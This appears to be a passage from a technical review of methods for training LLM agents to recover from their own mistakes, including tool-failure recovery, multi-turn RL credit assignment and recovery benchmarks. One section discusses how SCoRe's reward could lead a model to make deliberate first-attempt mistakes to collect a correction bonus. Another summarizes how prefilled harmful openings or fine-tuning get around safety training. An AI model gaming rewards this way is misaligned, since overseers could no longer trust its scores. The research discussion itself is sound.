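Tool failures are easier to study because the tool reports them. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (*PALADIN*, 2025) injected faults such as timeouts and malformed replies into recorded tool-use trajectories, then had GPT-5 write a recovery from each. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on the resulting 50,000-plus trajectories, putting extra weight on the recovery steps.

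PALADIN measures recovery directly, as the share of failures that the agent overcomes. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, this share rose from 24% to 90%, but much of the improvement came from outside the model. When a tool fails, PALADIN looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and carries out the recovery action given there. Without this lookup, the trained model recovered from 61% of failures. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 22% before training, 49% after training alone and 80% with the lookup added.

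Even the rates without the lookup probably overstate what the models would achieve in practice, because GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results. A model could score well by learning the kind of recovery that GPT-5 favours. The faults also came from the tools rather than the models, and retrying after a timeout doesn't require an agent to recognise that its earlier reasoning was wrong.

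Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, train on the student's own failed calls. Fission-GRPO adds a step to GRPO:

1. The student attempts tool calls, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. When a call is wrong, the method adds the call and an error message to the history.
3. The student makes several new attempts from that history.
4. GRPO rewards the attempts that do better than the others.

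In the last step, the failed call serves only as context. The method uses the most recent failures first so that they match the current student. Fixed rules produce the error message for calls in the wrong format, while a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model writes it for other mistakes after seeing both the failed call and the correct one.

On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters solved 42.75% of tasks after training with GRPO and 46.75% after training with Fission-GRPO. Extra training doesn't explain the improvement, because Fission-GRPO still led by 5.0 points in one comparison and 2.4 in another when both methods used the same number of updates.

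Zhang and colleagues also found that success without any error rose by an average of 1.75 points, while success after at least one error rose by 5.7 points. This is the clearest evidence among these agent experiments that training on a student's own mistakes improves recovery. It isn't conclusive, because the two models made different mistakes, and the better model's may have been easier to fix. The benchmark also allows up to 20 retries per error, so a student could improve just by varying its calls.

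Much of the gain comes from the error messages. With one generic message for every failure, Fission-GRPO reached 44.0%, 1.25 points above GRPO. The message writer sees the correct call, so its messages could reveal the answer, but human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not. The messages still identify the fault more precisely than those from many real tools. The student receives them only in training, so it must have learned something that carries over to ordinary error messages.

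### Explaining mistakes instead of correcting them

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes *retrospection-only fine-tuning*, which trains a coding agent on explanations of its own attempts, without corrected actions. After attempting a task, the agent writes an explanation of what happened, covering a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, and what to do differently. It trains only on the explanation, with the whole attempt as masked context. In later attempts, the agent doesn't see the explanation or write a new one.

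If the yamllint student failed, its target might be a note that it had settled on linter.py before checking where the program reads the "ignore" setting. The note could mention the bad edit and the correct one, but neither edit would itself be a target.

Twenty updates of training on explanations raised the score of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO, which trains on actions, reached 48.0% after 40 updates and took considerably longer. The difference is only six issues, so training on explanations worked about as well as training on actions. The score was the same when the student wrote its explanations without knowing whether its fix had passed the final tests, perhaps because it had already run tests of its own.

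Light and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to label individual turns in recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates on explanations, 32% of correct turns had become more likely, compared with 21% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, which gives a single reward for the whole attempt, the figures were 44% and 45%. So explanations seem to help the student tell its good actions from its bad ones better than a single reward does.

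That would make mistakes less likely, but it isn't evidence of recovery. The student explains its mistakes after the attempt is over, so it gets no direct training in how to continue from a bad edit. The main results are solve rates, which don't show whether the trained agent handles its remaining mistakes any better.

### Could a model learn to make mistakes so that it can fix them?

A model rewarded for correcting itself might learn to start with a mistake. SCoRe's reward allows this. Two correct answers in a row earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, which makes correcting a deliberate mistake worth more than answering correctly both times. The model can learn to exploit this only if the second attempt's bonus also counts towards the first attempt.

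There is no sign that the model exploited this loophole, since its first attempt was correct 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. But the experiment was short, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to find such loopholes. A safer reward would make two correct answers worth at least as much as a correction, for instance by keeping α at 1 or below.

In supervised fine-tuning, the danger is training on mistakes without masking them. Random false starts did little harm in the mathematics experiments, but with r = 0.5 the models went back two to four times on hard problems. Masking the mistakes made them go back less often.

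### Do the models check too much?

Training on corrections could also make a model double-check work that is already right. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, this training didn't make solutions longer, since correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary calculations. With PALADIN, Gemma's average number of steps per task rose from about 2.1 to 3.2, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 3.2 to 2.8. Some of Gemma's extra steps must be useful, because an agent has to take another step to recover from a failed call.

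Unnecessary revision does more harm when it changes a right answer. This was the main fault of the untrained model in SCoRe's mathematics test, and training nearly eliminated it. But SCoRe still requires a second attempt at every problem, and neither SCoRe nor RISE teaches a model when to stop checking. A coding agent can partly avoid unnecessary revision by running tests and revising only when they fail.

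The content of the training examples can also change how many turns an agent takes. When Light and colleagues asked their student model to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer turns than with the standard instructions.

### Does recovery extend to unfamiliar mistakes?

A model can learn to repair another model's mistakes and still fail to repair its own. In the programming experiments for SCoRe, fine-tuning on paired wrong and right answers taught Gemini 1.0 Pro to repair 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe did (60.6%). But when each model had to revise its own programs, the fine-tuned model's score fell 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose 12.2. Testing a model only on planted mistakes could therefore miss its failure to correct its own.

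The benefits of RISE carried over better from harder problems to easier ones than the reverse. Llama 2 trained on competition problems gained 13.3 points from revising its answers to grade-school problems, but when trained on grade-school problems, it gained only 0.1 points from revising its answers to competition problems. The model may have been unable to solve most of the competition problems however often it tried.

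Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates above 79% for PALADIN on types of failure missing from the lookup list. However, several of their figures for these new failures are identical to those from their main test, so it is hard to tell how well the method generalises.

Collecting new mistakes as the model changes helps, but how much depends on the method. Fission-GRPO did worse when its corrective updates were too infrequent. With retrospection, the model scored 49.2% when trained on fresh attempts and explanations and 48.0% when trained on a fixed set from the original model, a difference of only six issues.

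Safety training has a similar problem. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that such training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If an attacker gets a model to begin a harmful answer, the model tends to continue it. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that start with a harmful opening and then turn to a refusal, it became much better at returning to refusal. Later work found that attackers can still get around this protection with much longer harmful openings or further fine-tuning, so the model had learned to recover from the kind of opening it practised on, but not in every case.

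## What carries over to multi-turn reinforcement learning?

A model's mistakes change as it trains, so its recovery data has to change too. In multi-turn reinforcement learning (RL), this happens automatically because the student repeatedly attempts tasks and trains on its latest attempts according to their rewards. This removes most of the mismatch that DAgger repairs, but ordinary RL has no teacher to show the student what it should have done instead.

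### The policy gradient over many turns

RL adjusts the model's weights θ to raise its average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], over the trajectories τ that it produces. If h_t is the history before turn t, a_t the model's output and o_t the reply, the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | h_t) · P(o_t | h_t, a_t)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The replies depend on what the model writes but not directly on its weights, so their terms drop out when we ask how the sum changes with θ. What remains is the policy gradient:

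∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

The *advantage* A_t measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. In the simplest version, it is the reward for the whole attempt minus an average reward.

E averages over trajectories from the current model, so the histories h_t contain its current mistakes at their current rates. If the yamllint student makes its bad edit in 30% of attempts, about 30% of its training attempts contain that edit. If the edit becomes rarer, so do the histories that include it. DAgger needs several rounds of data collection to get close to this match between the training histories and the model's current behavior.

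In practice, some mismatch remains. Generating attempts is slow, so many systems update the model several times on one batch, and by the later updates the attempts come from an older version of the model. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, within limits. This accounts for the change in the token's own probability, but not for the change in how often the model would reach the history before it. In *RAGEN*, which presents a system for training agents with RL, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list frequent collection of new attempts among the conditions for stable training.

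The software that generates the attempts also often differs from the software that computes the updates. Small numerical differences between them can give the same token different probabilities, so even new attempts may be slightly off-policy. A different mismatch arises when another language model plays the customer. The student's own turns are on-policy, but real customers may reply in ways the student has never encountered.

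The effect of RL can also depend on how many turns the model gets. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could submit a program, see which tests failed and revise it, for up to ten turns. With all ten turns available, RL raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 56.8% to 66.5%. With a quarter of the turns, RL lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5%. Varying the turn limit during training fixed this, and the model solved 66.8% of problems with all ten turns and 45.5% with a quarter of them.

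### What each method learns after a bad edit

The formula that Li and colleagues use to compare training methods also shows what the yamllint student can learn from each method at the turn after the student's bad edit. Scheduled sampling fits the formula too, though they don't include it in their comparison.

| Method | Source of histories | Source of targets | Weight | What it can teach after the bad edit |
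|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher trajectories | teacher | teacher | 1 | nothing directly, if the teacher never makes the edit |
| Scheduled sampling | reference, mixed with student | reference | 1 | the reference's next action, even if it no longer fits |
| DAgger | student, mixed with teacher | teacher | 1 | the teacher's next action, such as undoing the edit |
| On-policy distillation | student | student | log of the teacher's probability minus log of the student's | which of the student's own actions the teacher finds likelier |
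| RL | student | student | advantage | which of the student's own actions led to better results |

Like DAgger, RL trains the student on histories that the student's own actions produce, but its targets are also the student's own outputs. It can therefore change how often the student undoes a bad edit only if the student sometimes does so already. However, RL weights those outputs by their results rather than by a teacher's opinion, so the student can become better than any available teacher.

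### Eight attempts at one bug

GRPO, the RL method in several of the experiments so far, compares attempts at the same task. If attempt i gets reward R_i, every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the student attempts the yamllint task eight times, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing.

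If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failed one gets −0.38. Suppose the successful attempt made the bad edit to linter.py, undid it and then fixed config.py. All three actions get +2.65, including the bad edit. Another attempt might have gone straight to config.py but corrected only one of the two faulty places. Its good decisions get −0.38 along with its oversight.

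Over many groups, much of this noise cancels out. Suppose half of all attempts contain the bad edit, and 5% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. In a group with one success, the successful attempt has a one-in-five chance of containing the edit, and about four of the failed attempts contain it. The advantages attached to the edit then add up to about −0.9 per group on average, so training does make the edit less likely.

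This works only because the edit lowers the chance of success. If the student always repaired it in time, attempts with and without the edit would succeed equally often, and the reward would not discourage it. RL on final results therefore discourages a mistake only to the extent that it leads to failure. That may be acceptable for an edit that one command can undo, but a model that keeps making such edits will do worse when it has few turns left.

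The opposite problem is that the student may almost never produce a recovery. If it undoes the bad edit 1% of the time, eight attempts containing the edit have only an 8% chance of including a recovery. *PivotOPD* (2026) found that students' own trajectories rarely contain recoveries from their most damaging mistakes. On-policy distillation lowered the overall failure rate from 79% to 56% of held-out tasks, but failures after such a mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The correct action still had a probability below 1% at every damaging turn examined. These figures come from distillation, but RL faces the same obstacle because it also trains on the student's own output.

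### Three ways to give better credit

One way to separate good turns from bad ones is to train a second model, called a *critic*, to predict the final reward from the history. PPO, an older RL method than GRPO, does this. In its simplest form, the advantage of a turn is

A_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

where r_t is any immediate reward and V is the critic's prediction. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1 after the bad edit, the edit gets −0.2. If undoing it restores the prediction to 0.3, the undo gets +0.2, even if the attempt later fails for another reason. Like AggreVaTe, this scores an action by what it leads to. But AggreVaTe assumes that the teacher will finish the task, whereas the critic predicts what will happen if the student does. A good critic therefore wouldn't recommend a rewrite that only the teacher could complete.

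The critic's predictions have to be accurate, which is harder in some environments than in others. In RAGEN, PPO was more stable than GRPO on a simple gambling task and on Sokoban, but less stable on a version of Frozen Lake. In that game, the player has to cross ice without falling into holes, and moves have random results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the value of a position hard to predict.

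GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, assigns credit to individual turns without a critic. It finds turns in different attempts that start from the same environment state and compares what followed. If several yamllint attempts reach the same damaged version of linter.py, GiGPO can compare those that undo the edit with those that edit the file again. It adds the result of this comparison to the advantage for the whole attempt. If no other attempt reaches the same state, the turn gets only the whole-attempt advantage. Matching on the environment ignores the agent's text, so two attempts with identical code count as being in the same state even if one history contains a false diagnosis.

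Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They used a Frozen Lake game without random moves and the programming problems with test feedback. Scores are the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Training | Frozen Lake, a quarter of the turns | Frozen Lake, all turns | Programming, a quarter of the turns | Programming, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
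| None | 30.3% | 61.6% | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 72.4% | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 76.5% | 28.8% | 58.8% |
| PPO, with a critic | 38.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6% | 73.5% | 38.1% | 61.2% |

Both kinds of turn-level credit helped on Frozen Lake, where attempts often pass through the same squares and the value of a position is easy to learn. In programming, neither did better than GRPO with all the turns, and neither prevented the loss when turns were scarce. Attempts at a programming problem rarely produce the same code, so GiGPO has little to compare. Asking a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate each action from 0 to 10 didn't give consistently useful credit either. Turn-level credit seems to help mainly when good turns are easy to tell from bad ones, which isn't usually the case for coding agents.

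The third approach changes where attempts begin. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, started from mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly always solved. With 0/1 rewards, the strength of GRPO's signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. The signal is strongest at p = 0.5 and nearly disappears as p approaches 1. Their method works as follows:

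1. Sample 128 solutions to each problem, and choose problems with between one and seven wrong solutions.
2. Take one wrong solution to each problem and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. Have the model continue from each point several times, and keep the opening from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. Run RL from that opening, which serves only as context.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary RL on the same problems reached 40.7%. But RL on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems reached 44.0%, so most of the gain probably came from training on problems of the right difficulty rather than from practice with mistakes. A separate test gives better evidence of recovery. When the model had to continue from a wrong opening, its accuracy fell less than that of the comparison models. It also benefited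 slightly less from correct openings, which may mean it had become a little too likely to reject its earlier work.

If a restart comes too late, all eight attempts can fail again. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) truncated failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each point. In the paper's examples, the success rate was high from early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low from later ones. The model learns most from restarts near that drop, where some continuations succeed and others fail.

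### Are models better after errors once they have trained with RL?

The closest before-and-after test also comes from Zhu and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-4B the same histories before and after GRPO, half of them from each version's attempts, and sampled 16 next actions from each version. They scored the actions by their exact value in Frozen Lake or by the tests a program passed. They then repeated the comparison after inserting an error, either a random move away from the goal or a change by a smaller model that damaged the program.

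| Measure | Frozen Lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary histories where the trained version chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Histories with an inserted error where the trained version chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from an inserted error, before RL | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from an inserted error, after RL | 51.3% | 38.5% |

RL improved the model's actions after errors but not its ordinary actions. That fits a reward that doesn't penalize mistakes the model later repairs. A model with ten turns can also submit a rough program just to see which tests fail. During training on the programming problems, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10. However, action quality was measured on a fixed set of the original model's histories, which became less like the trained model's own as training went on. Some of the decline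 could therefore be covariate shift.

The inserted errors weren't the model's own, but a smaller test used real ones. It started from 191 histories that ended in a faulty tool call, roughly half from the model before RL and half from the model after it. The trained model corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the model before RL.

This is good evidence that RL improves recovery, but it doesn't show that RL reduces self-conditioning, because Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the share of errors in histories of the same length. The trained model may have become better at using test results and error messages, while the errors in its history still make further errors more likely.

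Nam and colleagues came closer to testing the influence of the errors themselves. They trained small models with PPO on multiple-choice questions, either in the ordinary way or with wrong answers planted in the prompt. These are average accuracies when the history contained three wrong answers to the same question:

| Model | Questions | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
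| Gemma 2, 2B | logical reasoning | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | social reasoning | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | logical reasoning | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | social reasoning | 42.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | logical reasoning | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | social reasoning | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

Ordinary RL helped little with the two Qwen models. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking models don't self-condition, and this result counts somewhat against one of them, that rewarding success is enough to stop a model from following its own errors. But the RL was brief and its prompts contained no errors, whereas an agent in multi-turn RL regularly trains on histories that contain its own mistakes.

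Planting errors helped much more, at least on social reasoning. Some of that gain may come from models learning to rule out the planted answer, which improves their chances if that answer is always wrong. The training also didn't reliably help models correct their own answers over successive attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that a model's own mistakes often occur on problems it can't solve anyway, so ignoring the bad answer isn't enough.

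### RL can reduce repetition or create it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied repetition in a game where the model repeatedly chooses among buttons that give different rewards. When they filled the history with repeats of one button, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time. But it was *greedy*, meaning it settled early on the best option it had found. With ten buttons and 50 turns, it tried only about 65% of the buttons on average, and few new ones after the tenth turn.

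These correspond to two causes of loops in agents. The small model copies its history, while the larger one repeats an action because nothing else it has tried looks better. Schmied and colleagues found that RL made the models explore more. According to Gumaan's summary of their results, RL reduces both faults but doesn't eliminate them.

Gumaan also tested the two small Qwen2.5 models that RAGEN uses by default, in RAGEN's own Sokoban format, before any RL. Recording an illegal move raised that move's probability by a factor of about 8 in the smaller model and 46 in the larger (geometric averages). Gumaan didn't have the computing time to test whether RL on Sokoban removes this copying.

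RL can also create repetition. In RAGEN, models with half a billion parameters improved at first on the gambling task and Sokoban, then collapsed. Early in training they reasoned about the gambling task in varied ways, but later they used nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. The model repeats itself across attempts, rather than repeating an error within one history. This still harms learning, because similar attempts get the same reward and produce no training signal. In one run on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90.

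Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by training only on the tasks where rewards varied most between attempts. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top half prevented the collapse. They also found that when the reward depended only on success, models wrote reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. So an agent can receive credit for a false diagnosis if its action happens to work.

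*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with checking. As GRPO made a 4-billion-parameter model more accurate at mathematics, the model also did more checking after reaching the right answer. It repeated its answer more often in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same problem. GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so it rewards the extra checking along with the reasoning that led to the answer. Some of this checking may be worthwhile, since the model has no confirmation during the attempt that its answer is right.

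To fix this, they cut a successful attempt soon after the answer appears, confirm that the shortened version still gives the right answer, and score it above the original. In the original attempt, they mask the part that both versions share so that the lower score doesn't penalize the reasoning that led to the answer. This shortened the reasoning while preserving accuracy.

The best-supported conclusion is that multi-turn RL can make a model better at continuing after an error. None of these studies isolates the effect of RL on self-conditioning, so it is still unknown whether RL also makes earlier errors less likely to cause new ones.

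### Which parts of the older methods carry over

| Part of an older method | Does it carry over to multi-turn RL? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger's histories | RL already has them | strong |
| DAgger's teacher labels | yes, as an addition, if a better teacher is available | moderate |
| Scheduled sampling's mixing | mostly unnecessary, though a gradual start can help | moderate |
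| Scheduled sampling's reference targets | no | strong |
| Recovery data as a starting point | probably, if the student rarely recovers by itself | weak |
| Recovery data as a continuing target | not as a fixed set | moderate |

The conclusion about *DAgger's histories* follows from the policy gradient itself, except where software, users or turn limits differ between training and deployment. Choosing which of the student's histories to practise from, as Kim and colleagues did, can still help.

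Teacher labels supply actions that the student wouldn't try. In the coding experiments by Li and colleagues, these labels raised scores far more than GRPO did, although GRPO had far fewer tasks to train on. *PivotOPD* uses labels more selectively. After a damaging mistake, the teacher names a recovery action for each of the next few turns. The student writes a response with that hint, then trains to write the same response without it. Teacher labels are less useful once the student is about as good as the teacher.

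RL doesn't need to mix reference actions into the student's histories, as scheduled sampling does, because those histories already come entirely from the student. Adding reference actions would make them less like the histories the student will encounter in use. A gradual schedule can still help a weak student get its first rewards, as it did in MIXER and some distillation curricula.

Reference targets would have the same flaw in RL as in scheduled sampling, because they may not fit the student's history. A reference solution is more useful as a source of tests, because the student can be rewarded for passing them by any route to a working fix.

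Fine-tuning on recovery data before RL could help even if the student doesn't yet recover reliably, because it gives RL more successful recoveries to reinforce. If a student undoes its bad edit 0.5% of the time, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts from that point will contain a recovery. If fine-tuning first raises the rate to 10%, 57% will. This argument is mostly arithmetic, and none of these studies ran the same RL with and without recovery data beforehand. The source of the mistakes probably matters too. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that supervised training on artificial errors didn't teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered a wide range of plausible ones.

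Kumar and colleagues found that a fixed set of recoveries goes out of date when used as a *continuing target*. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, progress levelled off with a fixed set of wrong openings and resumed when they collected new ones from the updated model. Fission-GRPO avoids this problem by using the student's recent failures.

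## How can one test a fix, and does editing the history do as well?

We can't tell from a higher score after training whether an agent makes fewer mistakes, recovers from more of them, or is less affected by the ones still in its history.

### Three fixes with almost the same error rate

Suppose an agent's history is either clean or contaminated by an earlier mistake. With a clean history, the agent errs on 2% of steps, and each of these errors contaminates the history. With a contaminated history, it errs on 14% of steps and has a 5% chance per step of recovering, which makes the history clean again. These numbers are only illustrative. In the long run, the share of steps with a contaminated history is

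0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 28.6%

The overall error rate is therefore 0.714 × 2% + 0.286 × 14%, or about 5.4%. Three different fixes bring it down by nearly the same amount:

| Agent | Error rate, clean history | Error rate, contaminated history | Recovers within 10 steps | Average errors in the 10 steps after contamination | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 14% | 40% | 1.17 | 5.4% |
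| Half as many first errors | 1% | 14% | 40% | 1.15 | 3.2% |
| Recovery chance raised to 20% per step | 2% | 14% | 89% | 0.76 | 3.1% |
| Less self-conditioning | 2% | 6% | 40% | 0.52 | 3.1% |

The agent that makes half as many first errors does almost as badly as the original once it has made one. To distinguish it from the agent with the higher recovery chance, a test has to measure what happens after a mistake.

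Results from real agents can be just as ambiguous. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests how well frontier models control robots directly, agents succeeded in 86% of episodes with no failed action, 72% of those with one or two, and 49% of those with three or more (averaged over 12 benchmarks). Failed actions could make later failures more likely, but harder tasks would also produce more failed actions and more failed episodes.

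### Five measurements that separate them

| Measurement | How to take it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| First-error rate | count mistakes only on turns whose history contains none | fewer first mistakes |
| Error rate by share of injected errors | plant different shares of wrong turns in histories of equal length, and score only the next action | less self-conditioning |
| Recovery within k turns | start just after a mistake and count repairs after, say, 1, 5 and 10 turns | better recovery |
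| Own errors against another model's | use new histories from the trained agent and a fixed set from another model | whether the agent can handle the mistakes it makes now |
| Unseen error types | leave some types of mistake out of training and test on them | whether recovery generalises |

Sinha and colleagues used the second measurement when they planted wrong totals. *ReflectPO* (2026) comes close to separating the first and third by reporting how often errors occur and how often the agent later corrects them. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of its attempts on one multi-turn tool-use benchmark and in 96% on τ²-bench. These figures depend on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to judge which steps were errors.

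The choice of k can change which agent or task looks better. In *AgentRoboCritic*, agents recovered from 41% of failed actions within ten actions on the RoboDojo benchmark and 25% on the Astranomy benchmark. By the end of the episode, the order had reversed, with 57% on RoboDojo and 63% on Astranomy.

A recovery test should also check whether recovery was still possible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays a coding agent's attempt up to each step, applies the known correct repair and runs the tests again. If the repair still works, the agent could have succeeded from there. If it doesn't, the agent may need to undo something first, or the damage may be permanent. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, counts a state as restored only if the same later actions would have the same results as in the correct state.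 By this standard, the agents it tested rarely tried to recover unaided and were poor at it when they did.

The fourth measurement needs both sets of histories. A fixed set keeps the difficulty constant, which allows a fair comparison before and after training. But Kumar and colleagues found that a model could learn to repair another model's programs and still fail to repair its own. New histories avoid this problem, but the mistakes that remain after training may be harder or easier to repair than the earlier ones.

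For the fifth, *ParaRecover* (2026) provides real and injected errors of 14 types in agents that call several tools at once. It separates errors confined to the previous round from those that have spread over several rounds.

### Benchmarks that start from a failed attempt

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes one of the first benchmarks to start agents partway through a failed attempt. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had GPT-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the attempts that failed. Other models then had to finish those tasks from the state GPT-4o-mini had left.

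The five models tested averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% on the recovery tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had solved only 20.2% of the original tasks, came first. Letta concludes that recovering from errors is a separate ability from solving tasks from scratch. The change in ranking is better evidence for this than the drop in scores, because the recovery set excludes every attempt in which GPT-4o-mini succeeded, and those were probably on easier tasks.

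Letta also varied what the new agent received. Performance fell when the agent got only the altered environment, fell further when it also got a summary of the earlier actions, and was worst when it got the full record of those actions. This suggests that both the damaged environment and the record of mistakes do harm. But the record came from a weaker model, and an agent's own history may affect it differently.

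In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents resume their own failed attempts at long computer tasks involving several applications. Human annotators confirmed the first uncorrected mistake in each attempt, and the agent took over 0 to 25 steps after it, without being warned of the mistake. The best agent, GPT 5.5, solved only 25.5% of the tasks, even though a task counted as solved if any of three tries succeeded.

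GPT 5.5 solved 85.0% of the original tasks from a clean start, but each recovery task typically combines three original tasks, and the agent has already failed it once. To measure how much harm the mistake did, one would need to run the same agent on the recovery tasks from the beginning.

Most of these mistakes were hard to see. The median delay before a mistake became evident was 17 steps, whereas a failed tool call usually produces an error message at once. Runs in which the agent noticed something wrong succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% compared with 12.2%, averaged over the six agents). Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but then left it in place or repaired only some of its consequences.

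### Shorter histories and self-checks

If errors in the history cause further errors, removing the earlier ones might work as well as training. Sinha and colleagues tried the simplest version, a *sliding window* that keeps only the most recent turns. In their running-total task, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. A smaller window removes both errors and length, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors. The method also suits this task better than most because only the latest total matters. With such a window, the yamllint agent could have no record at turn 40 that it had edited linter.py at turn 3.

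Ordinary conversations may need less history than agents do. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested four models on real conversations, either replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary or keeping only the latest exchange. The answers were often as good as with the full history, even though the models used about an eighth of the text. But 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any history, while a message forty turns into a debugging session rarely does.

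Sinha and colleagues also kept the history and told the model to check its previous total, recalculating it if necessary, before each new answer. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first. But the checks added so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

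### Rewriting the record of a failed call

If the model repeats errors by copying them, a narrower edit is to hide the text of the failed call but still show that it failed. Gumaan compared six ways of handling failures in the simulated office, using a half-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks. The model always chose its most likely next token.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Attempts that end in a loop |
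|---|---|---|---|
| The call and error message stay in the history | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| The software deletes the failed step, and the model retries | 33% | 80% | 67% |

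The methods that reduced repetition most didn't raise the number of tasks solved. One reason is that the model could avoid repeating itself exactly without getting closer to a working call. In one attempt with blocking, it kept its faulty file-writing call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Another reason is that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call, which no change to the history would fix.

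The instruction not to repeat calls, by contrast, raised success by 17 points, or four tasks, but the drop in repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan gives no firm explanation for the extra successes. When he measured probabilities directly, he found that the instruction barely changed the chance of repeating a failed call.

Descriptions also worked less well for mistakes the model was already likely to make. In Gumaan's study of games, small models repeated 60% of such moves when the history contained only a description, compared with 38% after the ordinary record. Seeing the move itself apparently helped them avoid it. In free play, the description did no better than the ordinary record: repeats made up 75% of failed moves with the description and 72% with the ordinary record. Blocking nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves hardly changed (79%,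 compared with 81%) because the models made different illegal moves instead.

### Should the agent start again with a clean history?

In both of Gumaan's studies, deleting the failure from the history and retrying produced the most repetition of any method. In the games, 94% of failed moves after such a retry were repeats. Yet Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the history before every retry.

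In Yang's model, an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ if the history is clean and with a lower probability p₁ if it contains a failed attempt. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Clearing the history replaces p₁ with p₀. Since the model assumes that p₀ is higher, a clean retry always wins.

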